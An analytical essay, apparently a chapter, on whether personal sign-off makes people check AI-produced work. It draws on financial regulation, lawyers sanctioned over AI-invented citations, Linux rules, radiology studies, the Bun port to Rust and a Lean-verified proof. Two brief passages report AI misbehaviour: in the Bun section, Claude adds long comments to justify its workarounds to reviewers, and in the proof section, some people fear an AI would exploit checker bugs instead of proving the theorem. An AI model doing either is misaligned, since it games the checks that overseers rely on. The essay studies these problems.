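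These cases do not establish how often boards act. Each state disciplines its own engineers, so no regulator's annual report gives a national total. A state's total can also be misleading, because it may combine engineers who sold their seals with others who missed a training deadline or let a licence lapse. A more useful figure would be the share of engineers sealing work outside their responsible charge who are disciplined for it. Boards can count the engineers they discipline for this, but not everyone who does it, because they rely mostly on complaints. The engineer's seal may well be the most strictly enforced of the three sign-offs, but nobody can confirm this from a list of disciplinary orders.

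### Few cases because people behave, or because nobody looks

British regulators do not regard the small number of sanctions as a sign of failure. The FCA says the regime should not be "seen as primarily an enforcement tool", because its supervisors also use it in their routine dealings with firms. Mark Steward, then its head of enforcement, said in 2020 that people had expected tough enforcement, but that firms had responded by giving senior managers a better view of their business. Firms largely agree. In the FCA's review, 89% of respondents thought the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 71% thought it had improved conduct and the soundness of firms.

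But several respondents also told the FCA that it had punished too few people, and that the threat would become a weaker deterrent. When the regime had led to only one fine, the consultancy Bovill said its effectiveness "remains under question", according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*.

Simon Morris, a lawyer interviewed by Global Relay, thinks the FCA now prefers to stop problems early, for instance by restricting what a firm may do, rather than punish people afterwards. That would be a good reason for having few disciplinary cases, but the FCA takes this early action against firms. It can also restrict a senior manager's approval without the manager's agreement, and it did not do so in either of the last two financial years.

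Enforcement should be judged by the share of careless sign-offs that are punished, not by the number of sanctions. Suppose signers approve 10,000 systems a year and the regulator punishes ten sign-offs as careless. If only 20 were careless, it caught half, and the rule is working very well. If 2,000 were careless, it caught one in 200. To find out which, the regulator could pick 200 sign-offs at random, including those for systems that work perfectly, and examine what each signer did before signing. It would probably find at most one careless sign-off if 20 of the 10,000 were careless, and about 40 if 2,000 were.

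Repeating the exercise every year would help show whether enforcement was the cause. The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024. If fear of the regulator keeps managers careful, inspectors should have found more carelessness after that fall, or at least after law firms publicised it. If they found no change, the share of careless signers in the sample would show whether managers were careful for other reasons, such as pride or a fear of losing customers, or had never been careful at all.

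Investigations also hurt people whom the regulator never sanctions. The 101 FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted an average of 62 months, according to Ashurst. A manager who spends five years under suspicion may find it hard to change jobs, even if she is one of the 93% whose cases Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) found ended without action. This probably frightens her colleagues, but it gives them little incentive to study a system, because careful managers suffer as much as careless ones until the case closes. The FCA's chair has admitted that it used to investigate almost every case that came in, and its chief executive wants no more than a third to end without action.

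### Who pays the fine

A penalty can change a signer's behaviour only if she bears it herself. Companies routinely insure their directors and officers, and the policies can cover legal fees and damages. After a five-year investigation, those fees could easily exceed the fine.

The fine itself is harder to pass on. The FCA forbids firms to pay a penalty it has imposed on one of their staff, or to insure against one, though they may insure the cost of the defence. American officers who settle with the SEC usually have to promise not to recover the penalty from an insurer or employer. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that a company could not protect its officers from having to repay their bonuses under Sarbanes-Oxley. Engineers' insurers pay clients for the damage a bad design does, but no one else can take on a signer's lost licence, ban, prison sentence or ruined reputation.

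So insurance weakens the threat of damages the most and the threat to a career the least. An employer can still compensate the signer for the risk in advance by paying her a higher salary. Unlike insurance, this leaves her incentive intact, because she loses the extra salary if she loses the job. Insurers may also charge more. In *SM&CR reform*, the law firm Kennedys expects the planned British reforms to increase the exposure of managers and their insurers, because they replace detailed rules with judgements that a regulator may later dispute.

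### What a signature costs the signer

The following illustration uses invented probabilities. A manager signs for an AI-designed system that has a 2% chance of failing seriously. If it fails, there is a 5% chance that a regulator will punish her, with a fine of £116,600, the amount the PRA set for Abarca before his discount. Her expected penalty is

0.02 × 0.05 × £116,600 ≈ £117.

If her time is worth £100 an hour, that equals about 70 minutes' work. If she considered only the fine, spending a week studying the system would not be worth her time. But if a sanction also ended a career worth £5 million to her, the expected loss would be £5,000, or 50 hours' work.

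The size of the loss matters most, because it is the assumption that can vary most. A career is worth about 43 times as much as the fine. Even if every failure led to a fine, the expected cost would be only £2,332, less than half the cost of a 5% risk to the career. Using the FCA's average fine for individuals in 2025/26, about £390,000, would raise the expected cost only from £117 to £390. Losing a career is a realistic assumption for the FCA's cases, since six of its eight conduct fines came with a ban, but less so for the PRA's, since Abarca was fined but not banned.

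The 5% chance of sanction after a failure is probably an overestimate. About 7% of the senior managers' cases that the FCA closed from 2022 to 2024 ended in a penalty or censure. At that rate, the FCA would have to investigate a senior manager after about three in every four failures for the chance of sanction to reach 5%.

A large expected loss still doesn't guarantee that she will study the system, because she can reduce it in other ways. Suppose that ten hours spent collecting reports and certificates would make her look diligent and cut the chance of a sanction to 1%, without making the system any safer. Forty hours of study would have the same effect on the chance of a sanction and would also halve the chance of failure. With a £5 million career at stake, her choices are:

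| What she does before signing | Cost of her time | Chance of failure | Chance of sanction after failure | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | 2% | 5% | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Collects documents | £1,000 | 2% | 1% | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Studies the system | £4,000 | 1% | 1% | £500 | £4,500 |

Collecting documents is the cheapest option, as the sceptics would predict. But if the regulator questions signers about the design after a failure, the documents no longer protect the signer. Her chance of a sanction goes back up to 5%, and collecting documents costs her £6,000 in all. Studying the system then becomes her best choice, even though the penalty hasn't increased.

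Legislators might prefer to increase the penalty, since that looks tougher and costs less than hiring people who can question an engineer. But a much larger penalty could deter even careful engineers, because studying a system reduces their risk without eliminating it. An engineer who studies 50 systems a year still faces an expected loss of £25,000, which a salary of £200,000 could easily cover. If long prison sentences made the sanction 20 times as bad for her, her expected loss would be equivalent to £500,000 a year, however hard she worked, and she would turn the job down. Regulators already have some concern about deterring qualified people from senior posts, and the FCA asked firms how to avoid it.

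Somebody would probably still take the job, perhaps a brave expert or an optimist who underestimates the risk. It might also be a manager a year from retirement who has only £200,000 of future earnings to lose and doesn't believe prosecutors would ever bring a case. At the original odds, signing without reading anything would cost that manager an expected £200, which they earn in two hours.

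## What happens when people sign for AI output now

Lawyers, programmers and doctors are already accountable by name for work that AI helped produce, so we can look at how signers behave instead of assuming probabilities. Courts offer the most evidence, because judges describe failures in public rulings.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading and written motion in a US federal civil case. The signer certifies that the document has no improper purpose, such as delay, that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. They certify this only to the best of their knowledge, but must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

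Rule 11 is stricter than the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley certification that covers the accounts, because it requires the signer to inquire before signing. A lawyer who files a brief without looking up the cases it cites has broken the rule even if she believed they were all real.

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned them in *Mata v. Avianca*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The penalty was $5,000. Rule 11 limits sanctions to what is needed to deter the signer and others from doing the same thing.

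### What it costs to get caught

Other lawyers have since done the same. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which contained 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve invented citations, but some involve false quotations or misdescribed real cases. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that, for a case to be included, the court must normally have found or implied that a party relied on such material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough.

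When the legal data company Vaquill analysed the database in October, it found 587 American entries involving a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000, which a lawyer charging $500 an hour earns in six hours. Payments ranged from $100 in a Hawaii case to $110,204 in an Oregon one, though the larger sums can include the other side's legal fees. Suspension is a heavier penalty. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months.

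Courts often punish lawyers more for what they do after being caught than for the original carelessness. Another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages honesty, but it also makes it less risky to skip checking the AI's output for anyone prepared to confess.

Some of these lawyers simply rubber-stamped filings. In a Florida case from 2025, a local lawyer signed and filed a response without checking it. The judge fined him $500 and his colleague, who had used AI, $1,000. A Delaware magistrate judge later found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but sanctioned only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys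 Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, apologised to a Manhattan bankruptcy judge for errors in an emergency motion it had filed in the Prince Global Holdings case. Some were AI hallucinations (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught the errors (Carrier Management, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that its standard review had missed them (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*). It then rechecked its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI (Law360, *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, 2026).

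*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission forum, treats the incident as conclusive proof that no human review can catch a confident AI's mistakes, but another law firm, which had a reason to look, did catch them. The incident is good evidence that a famous name and a formal review procedure do not guarantee that anyone has looked up the citations, particularly in an emergency. We can learn little from it about how often lawyers skip the check, because they apologise to judges only when a brief contains errors.

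### How many signers did check?

The whole database has the same limitation, since it leaves out every AI-assisted filing that caused no trouble. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American failures with some 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one failure per 41,000 cases. The true rate must be higher, as Clio acknowledges, because courts miss some fabrications and many of those cases involved no AI.

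A better test is to ask how many failures there would be if lawyers never checked. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The best model, from mid-2024, invented 1.23% of them, while GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a chance of containing at least one invention of

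1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰ ≈ 22% with the better model, and 1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ ≈ 74% with the worse one.

So if American lawyers had filed just 100,000 unchecked briefs of this kind in 2025, between 22,000 and 74,000 would have contained an invented case. The database has only 207 entries for American lawyers that year, so courts and opponents would have had to miss about 99% of these briefs, even though opponents gain from finding them and can do so in seconds.

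Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of lawyers in one survey used AI for legal research. Nobody knows how many let it draft whole briefs. Many also use tools that search real case law, which should invent fewer citations, and errors may cluster in a few bad drafts. Still, the numbers suggest that most lawyers who rely on AI for citations check them in some way before signing.

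People without lawyers are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because they sign under the same rule but have no licence to lose. They made up about 17% of plaintiffs in federal civil cases after generative AI became widespread, according to *The New Pro Se* (2026), but they account for 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database. The threat of losing a licence may make lawyers more careful. However, Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers often don't know that AI invents cases and can't afford the commercial databases, so lawyers' greater knowledge may explain more of the difference than their fear of losing a licence.

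An audit could show how common the problem is. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of these. Courts could audit a random sample of briefs using an existing tool from the non-profit Free Law Project, which compares citations with more than 18 million real ones.

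### Why the numbers are falling

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, he had found only 117 for the fourth quarter, though he may add more. Defenders of sign-off might conclude that the sanctions have begun to work.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI for the decline. ChatGPT's record had not improved steadily up to late 2025, but later models may be responsible. If fear of discipline were the main cause, lawyers' share of the cases should have dropped, because the other signers have no licence to protect. But their share of American cases only fell from 40% in 2025 (208 of 524) to 38% in 2026 up to 27 July (256 of 668), according to the database figures in Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026). These figures end before most of the decline, so they are only weak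 evidence against deterrence.

The threat of monetary sanctions may not have grown much, either. By Langham's figures, courts imposed them in 19% of the 2025 cases and 9% of the 2026 cases, although she describes a continuing crackdown. Some penalties in the 2026 cases may have come later. Still, a few very large awards can make headlines while the typical offender becomes less likely to pay anything.

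The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law, according to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free search |
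| The case exists but does not support the argument | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A service that tracks later rulings, usually by subscription |
| The brief concedes a point it could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

An automatic checker can help catch the easier mistakes. Liu and colleagues built one on GPT-5 that reliably spotted non-existent cases, and it found 83% of misdescribed cases and 53% of wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer still had to look into each one.

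Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that the quotations in one of his filings did not exist, he sent the court a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He evidently knew that AI makes mistakes, but he chose a quick fix over using his second chance to read the cases.

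### What "Signed-off-by" means in Linux

Programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, end each change with "Signed-off-by" and their name. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally certify what it stands for. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

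The line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text in which the signer states that they wrote the change or obtained it under a suitable licence, have the right to pass it on, and accept a permanent public record of the contribution. The certificate does not cover whether the code works. Linux has a separate line, "Reviewed-by", for someone who has examined a change and knows of no serious problem with it. A programmer who signs off on unread AI code may therefore have made no false statement, even though they ignored the instruction to review it.

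The rule, which took effect with Linux 7.0 and asks contributors to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line, also has no penalty. Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for it at a 2025 maintainers' meeting, promised to write something down but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

The maintainers, who decide which changes enter the kernel, probably do more than the signature to make contributors check their code. A maintainer can reject a change, ask why it works as it does, and remember who sent bad code last time. This resembles the accountability that improved people's thinking in psychological research, where a well-informed audience asked about their reasoning. Review also takes up the time of a few experts, and according to the documentation, maintainers waste too much of it on unverified bug reports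 and untested fixes.

It responds by making the sender do more of the work. An AI assistant that finds a significant bug should try to write a small program that triggers it, then write and test a fix and state anything it could not test. The assistant must never send the report itself. A maintainer can run such a program in minutes and so detect a false report quickly. However, the program cannot reveal a side effect that the fix will have three years later.

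### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In one week in early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change.

Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The senior vice president in charge wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the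 site. Amazon seems to have wanted more scrutiny of some changes, but it is unclear whether that included a formal signature.

The one incident that Amazon connects with AI would have been hard for an approver to stop. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If a senior colleague had reviewed the resulting change, it might have looked like any other change written by a person who could explain it. To object, the reviewer would have had to know that the explanation relied on an outdated page.

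Approvers also need time. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* pointed out that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, so any extra reviews would fall on a smaller staff. A senior engineer who spends 15 minutes on each change, and approves six a day from each of five colleagues, would spend seven and a half hours a day on reviews. Roytburg also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers at many companies, whose uninterrupted time for demanding work fell by 9% after they adopted AI. Amazon has not released figures on defects or review times from before and after March, so outsiders cannot tell whether the added friction helped.

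### Radiologists and the fear of overruling a machine

The forum post about Sullivan & Cromwell also describes a hypothetical radiologist who signs off on a thousand AI readings per shift without reviewing them. It gives no evidence that this happens, but experiments have measured how much radiologists follow an AI when it is wrong.

In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Expertise reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, as in the laboratory studies.

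Another 2023 experiment, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, suggests that fear of a written record can make this worse. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. For some healthy patients, the supposed AI reported a problem. The radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan for 51% of these patients without AI, 81% when they saw the false warning and believed it would be deleted, and 86% when they believed it would stay on file. Most of the increase came from the warning itself, and six radiologists is a very small sample, but the extra five percentage points are what one would expect if doctors worry about how a file will look in court.

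The worry seems justified. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The doctor's mistake was the same in every version, but the AI's reading varied:

| What the AI did | Blamed the doctor for the missed bleed | Blamed the doctor for the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
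| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Agreeing with the AI gave the doctor little or no protection, but overruling a correct warning made blame much more likely. Suppose a radiologist is fairly sure that a scan is clear, but the AI flags it. If she orders another scan, the patient bears most of the burden. If she overrules the AI and is wrong, her decision to overrule it becomes the best evidence against her. She can therefore have a personal reason to agree with the AI even when her own judgement is better. The percentages may not carry over to a courtroom, because the participants were online and did not hear witnesses or deliberate as a jury would.

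Liability can make signers rely on AI more or less, depending on what they expect others to criticise. In the video-call experiment described earlier, people used AI advice less when a stranger would see how much they had relied on it. A bank that saved every warning from its AI code reviewer, but not its engineers' reasons for dismissing some of them, would push the engineers to obey the warnings. It could instead record their reasons and how often the warnings turn out to be false. In the brain-bleed version of Bernstein's lawsuit, participants blamed the doctor less often if they knew that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong.

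### What to expect when faults appear late

The settings differ in how cheaply someone can check the AI's work, how soon a mistake shows, and how much time the signer has:

| What the person signs | Cost of a check | When a mistake shows | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Seconds for an invented case, perhaps an hour for a misdescribed one | Often within weeks | Short before a deadline |
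| Linux change | Minutes to run a test, much longer to judge side effects | Minutes to years | As long as the maintainer wants |
| Change to a shopping site | Low if a test covers the fault | Often within hours | Short if staff are few and changes are many |
| Reading of a scan | A second reader or another scan | Days for a bleed, possibly years for a cancer | Usually minutes |
| The bank's AI-written payment system | Weeks of study | At the first outage longer than 24 hours | Whatever the bank allows |

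Courts are unusually well suited to personal sign-off because invented cases are easy to find and opponents look for them. Most lawyers apparently do check, but hundreds a year do not, even though they could lose their licences. Checking the payment system takes weeks, and no customer will notice if the signer skips the check. More signers would probably skip it, and those who did some checking would probably concentrate on whatever is quick to verify, such as whether the system passed its million simulated payments. The 24-hour limit is like a needlessly conceded argument in a brief, which only somebody who knows the whole dispute can recognise.

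The Linux experience is more encouraging for a bank that lets an expert refuse a change and take as long as she needs. An approval step like the one reported at Amazon would help much less if she had 30 changes to read each day, because a fault that shows up late looks harmless in every one of them. Evidence from radiology suggests that an engineer who cannot test a design will tend to accept the AI's opinion of it and be especially reluctant to overrule a warning. If the AI reviewer gives no warning about long outages, she has little reason to look for a problem there.

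The bank could copy the most useful feature of the courts, an opponent, by paying a second team to look for faults before launch. The team would get the code and a month to study it, and would earn £10,000 for each serious fault it found. The signer would have to answer its objections in writing. The team would have a reason to ask about a 30-hour outage, just as Boies Schiller had a reason to look up Sullivan & Cromwell's citations, and the signer would face the question within weeks instead of years.

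## Can one person understand enough to sign?

One person could study a modest-sized payment system in a month, but would need years to read some of the programs that AI now writes. In May 2026, an engineer had Claude translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he did it in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

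### How long the reading would take

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,785 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read it. The Rust version is longer. Sumner's change added 1,009,272 lines to the project, and by July the Rust code came to about 780,000 lines.

A rate of 300 lines an hour may also be too fast. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied reviews of more than 600 programs and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* allows up to 500 lines an hour, but advises against giving a reviewer more than 400 lines at a time. The number of 40-hour weeks needed to read Bun once depends heavily on the rate:

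| What the signer reads | 500 lines an hour | 300 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Zig code | 27 weeks | 45 weeks | 67 weeks |
| The Rust code in July | 39 weeks | 65 weeks | 98 weeks |
| Every line the change added in May | 50 weeks | 84 weeks | 126 weeks |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's study found only a little over half of the defects. They were reviewing their own programs, so a signer who has never seen the code might need longer.

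At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. Keeping up would take 390 people, each reading 200 lines an hour. The AI's work cost about $165,000 at list prices, while paying someone $100 an hour to read July's code once would cost $390,000.

### How Sumner checked the port

Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but relied mainly on other checks. Bun's existing test suite worked for either language and contained more than a million checks. He merged the new version only after it had passed the whole suite on every operating system, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and their only job was to find faults. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences from the original.

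He was unusually well placed to sign for the result because he had written the first version of Bun and the translation kept its structure. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust. His design understanding came from the original, so he needed only control understanding of the translation. When AI designs a system from scratch, the signer has no human-written original to draw on.

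Sumner reports 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One concerned how Bun stores long file names. Claude had used a value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more, but presumably none of the tests did. A comment next to the number marked it as a stand-in, so a person who read that line would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

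The port also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, including crashes and memory leaks. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in making the project look successful. But if his figures are right, a rule requiring him to spend two years reading before release would have left users with more faults than it prevented.

### Signing for a proof that nobody has read

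On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a very large body of code, with no paper. The code was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. At 200 lines an hour, reading it would take one person more than 42 years of full-time work.

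The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct. They could do so because it is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds, and a mathematician could truthfully sign for each:

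- **The statement:** Lean's formal version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had vetted this version, which was already in Lean's standard library.
- **The code:** It compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- **The match:** The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in the library, according to two independent comparison tools.
- **The checkers:** Several programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

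The last ground matters because the checkers are software and can have faults. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI became very good at finding bugs in them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. Under his supervision, Claude wrote a new checker and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Lean's older checker verified that proof, so nobody has to rely on Claude to know it is correct. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and a fault could remain in the software that turns the checker's code into a running program. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner had AI translate the checker into another language to guard against such a fault.

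None of this would let the mathematician sign a statement that she understands the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks, which all succeeded, and used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Control understanding was enough for mathematicians to be sure that the theorem was true well before any of them could explain why.

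### Why a payment system is harder to specify

A computer can check a proof only against a precise statement, and people can get the statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the faulty version, so people would discover the mistake. A mistake is harder to notice when the statement is true but weaker than its author intended. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

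Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. One company's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 28 hours. When the post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most important definitions.

Engineers face a worse version of this problem because they have to describe the world as well as the system. Suppose the bank wants a proof that its payment system never pays twice. A customer may deliberately send her landlord £800 twice in one day, so the engineers define a duplicate as a second payment with the same ID number. They prove that the system never processes a duplicate within 24 hours of the original payment. The proof is correct, but the system still pays twice after a 30-hour outage.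 The engineers could instead prove that it never pays twice, assuming no outage lasts more than 24 hours. A checker would confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but it could not determine how long outages last.

Some parts of a system have exact specifications. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar and test whether the real code gives the same answers, according to Lean's website. This works well because an access rule has a right answer for every request. A bank could prove much about its payment system this way, but someone would still have to sign for the assumptions behind the proofs.

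### Dividing the system or narrowing the claim

Several people could each sign for a part of the system, which would make signing feasible. Sumner split the Rust version of Bun into about 100 parts, averaging 7,800 lines each. At 200 lines an hour, 100 engineers could read the whole program in a week, and each would have design understanding of one part.

If each person checks only one part, they can miss problems in how the parts fit together. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs. Most pairs have little to do with each other, but Sumner found it especially hard to untangle parts that depended on one another in a circle. At the bank, one engineer could correctly approve the code that retries payments and another the code that deletes old numbers, and neither would see that the two together cause the double payment. At the Hyatt Regency, the engineers and the steel fabricator each thought the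 other had designed the connection that failed.

The bank could ask each signer to write down what their part needs from the others, and make one person responsible for comparing the lists. The first engineer would write that retries need the payment numbers for as long as an outage lasts, and the second would write that the system keeps them for 24 hours. The conflict would then be fairly easy to see. But people can list only the needs they know about, so this would not catch every conflict.

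One person could instead sign only for the specification and the tests. This preserves control understanding and some knowledge of what the system is for. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports that aviation regulators already require makers of aircraft software to keep documents that let an auditor trace each requirement through the code's development. But the signer can be wrong about the tests, as the limit on file names in Bun shows. The risk is greater if the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, because it may make the same mistaken assumption in both. Bun's tests carried less of this risk because they existed before the port.

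### Slower, simpler or better explained

A rule could also limit how much a firm may change at once. Someone who reads carefully for four hours a day gets through about 4,000 lines a week. If no release could change more lines than that, signers could continue to understand the design as long as they stayed in the job. But at that rate the Bun port would have taken almost four years, and urgent repairs might have to wait. Firms might also move complexity into settings or purchased components that the limit didn't count.

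A simpler design is often better. The bank's system deletes payment numbers to save storage. If it handles 10 million payments a day and each number takes 16 bytes, keeping every number for a year would require about 58 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A signer who asked why the system deletes the numbers could have had the deletion removed, and nobody would need to understand its dangers.

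AI may be able to do much of the simplifying. Five days after Alpöge's release, a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein checked that one too. At 200 lines an hour, reading it would take less than ten weeks instead of 42 years, though shorter proofs can be denser and so take longer per line. In engineering, a simpler design can also cost more. The roof of 9,000 different struts used half the steel of an ordinary one, and a client might reasonably refuse to pay for twice the steel just so that an engineer could understand the roof more easily.

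AI can also write explanations of its designs, which could help people keep understanding them with much less work than reading all the code. But a fluent explanation can make a bad design look sensible. During the Bun port, Claude began to add suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. A signer could check an explanation by using it to predict what the system will do in an unusual situation, then testing the system in that situation. If she predicts that the system will pay once after a 30-hour outage and it pays twice, either the explanation or her understanding of it is wrong.

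All of these measures work better if signers can safely refuse. A protected right to refuse lets signers insist on the time, tests or simplifications they need, though it does not itself create understanding. To stop employers from asking someone else to sign instead, a law could require them to record every refusal and show the record to the next signer and the regulator. The next signer would then find it hard to claim that nobody had warned them.

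### What California asked AI executives to sign

In 2024, California came close to requiring personal sign-off from AI developers. The June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, unless they qualified for an exemption. Every year, each developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a certification, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying with the bill's safety requirements. The certification would also have had to include an assessment of how dangerous the model was and whether the company's safety plan might fail to prevent harm.

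Technology companies and investors objected strongly. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out that perjury can lead to four years in prison and predicted that developers would leave the state. Brookings, a think tank, said that critics misrepresented the bill when they claimed honest mistakes could send developers to jail. Brookings had the better legal argument, because perjury requires a knowing falsehood. But under section 125 of California's Penal Code, making an unqualified statement without knowing it to be true is equivalent to making one known to be false. An executive who signed without understanding the model therefore had more reason to worry than one who checked carefully and made a mistake.

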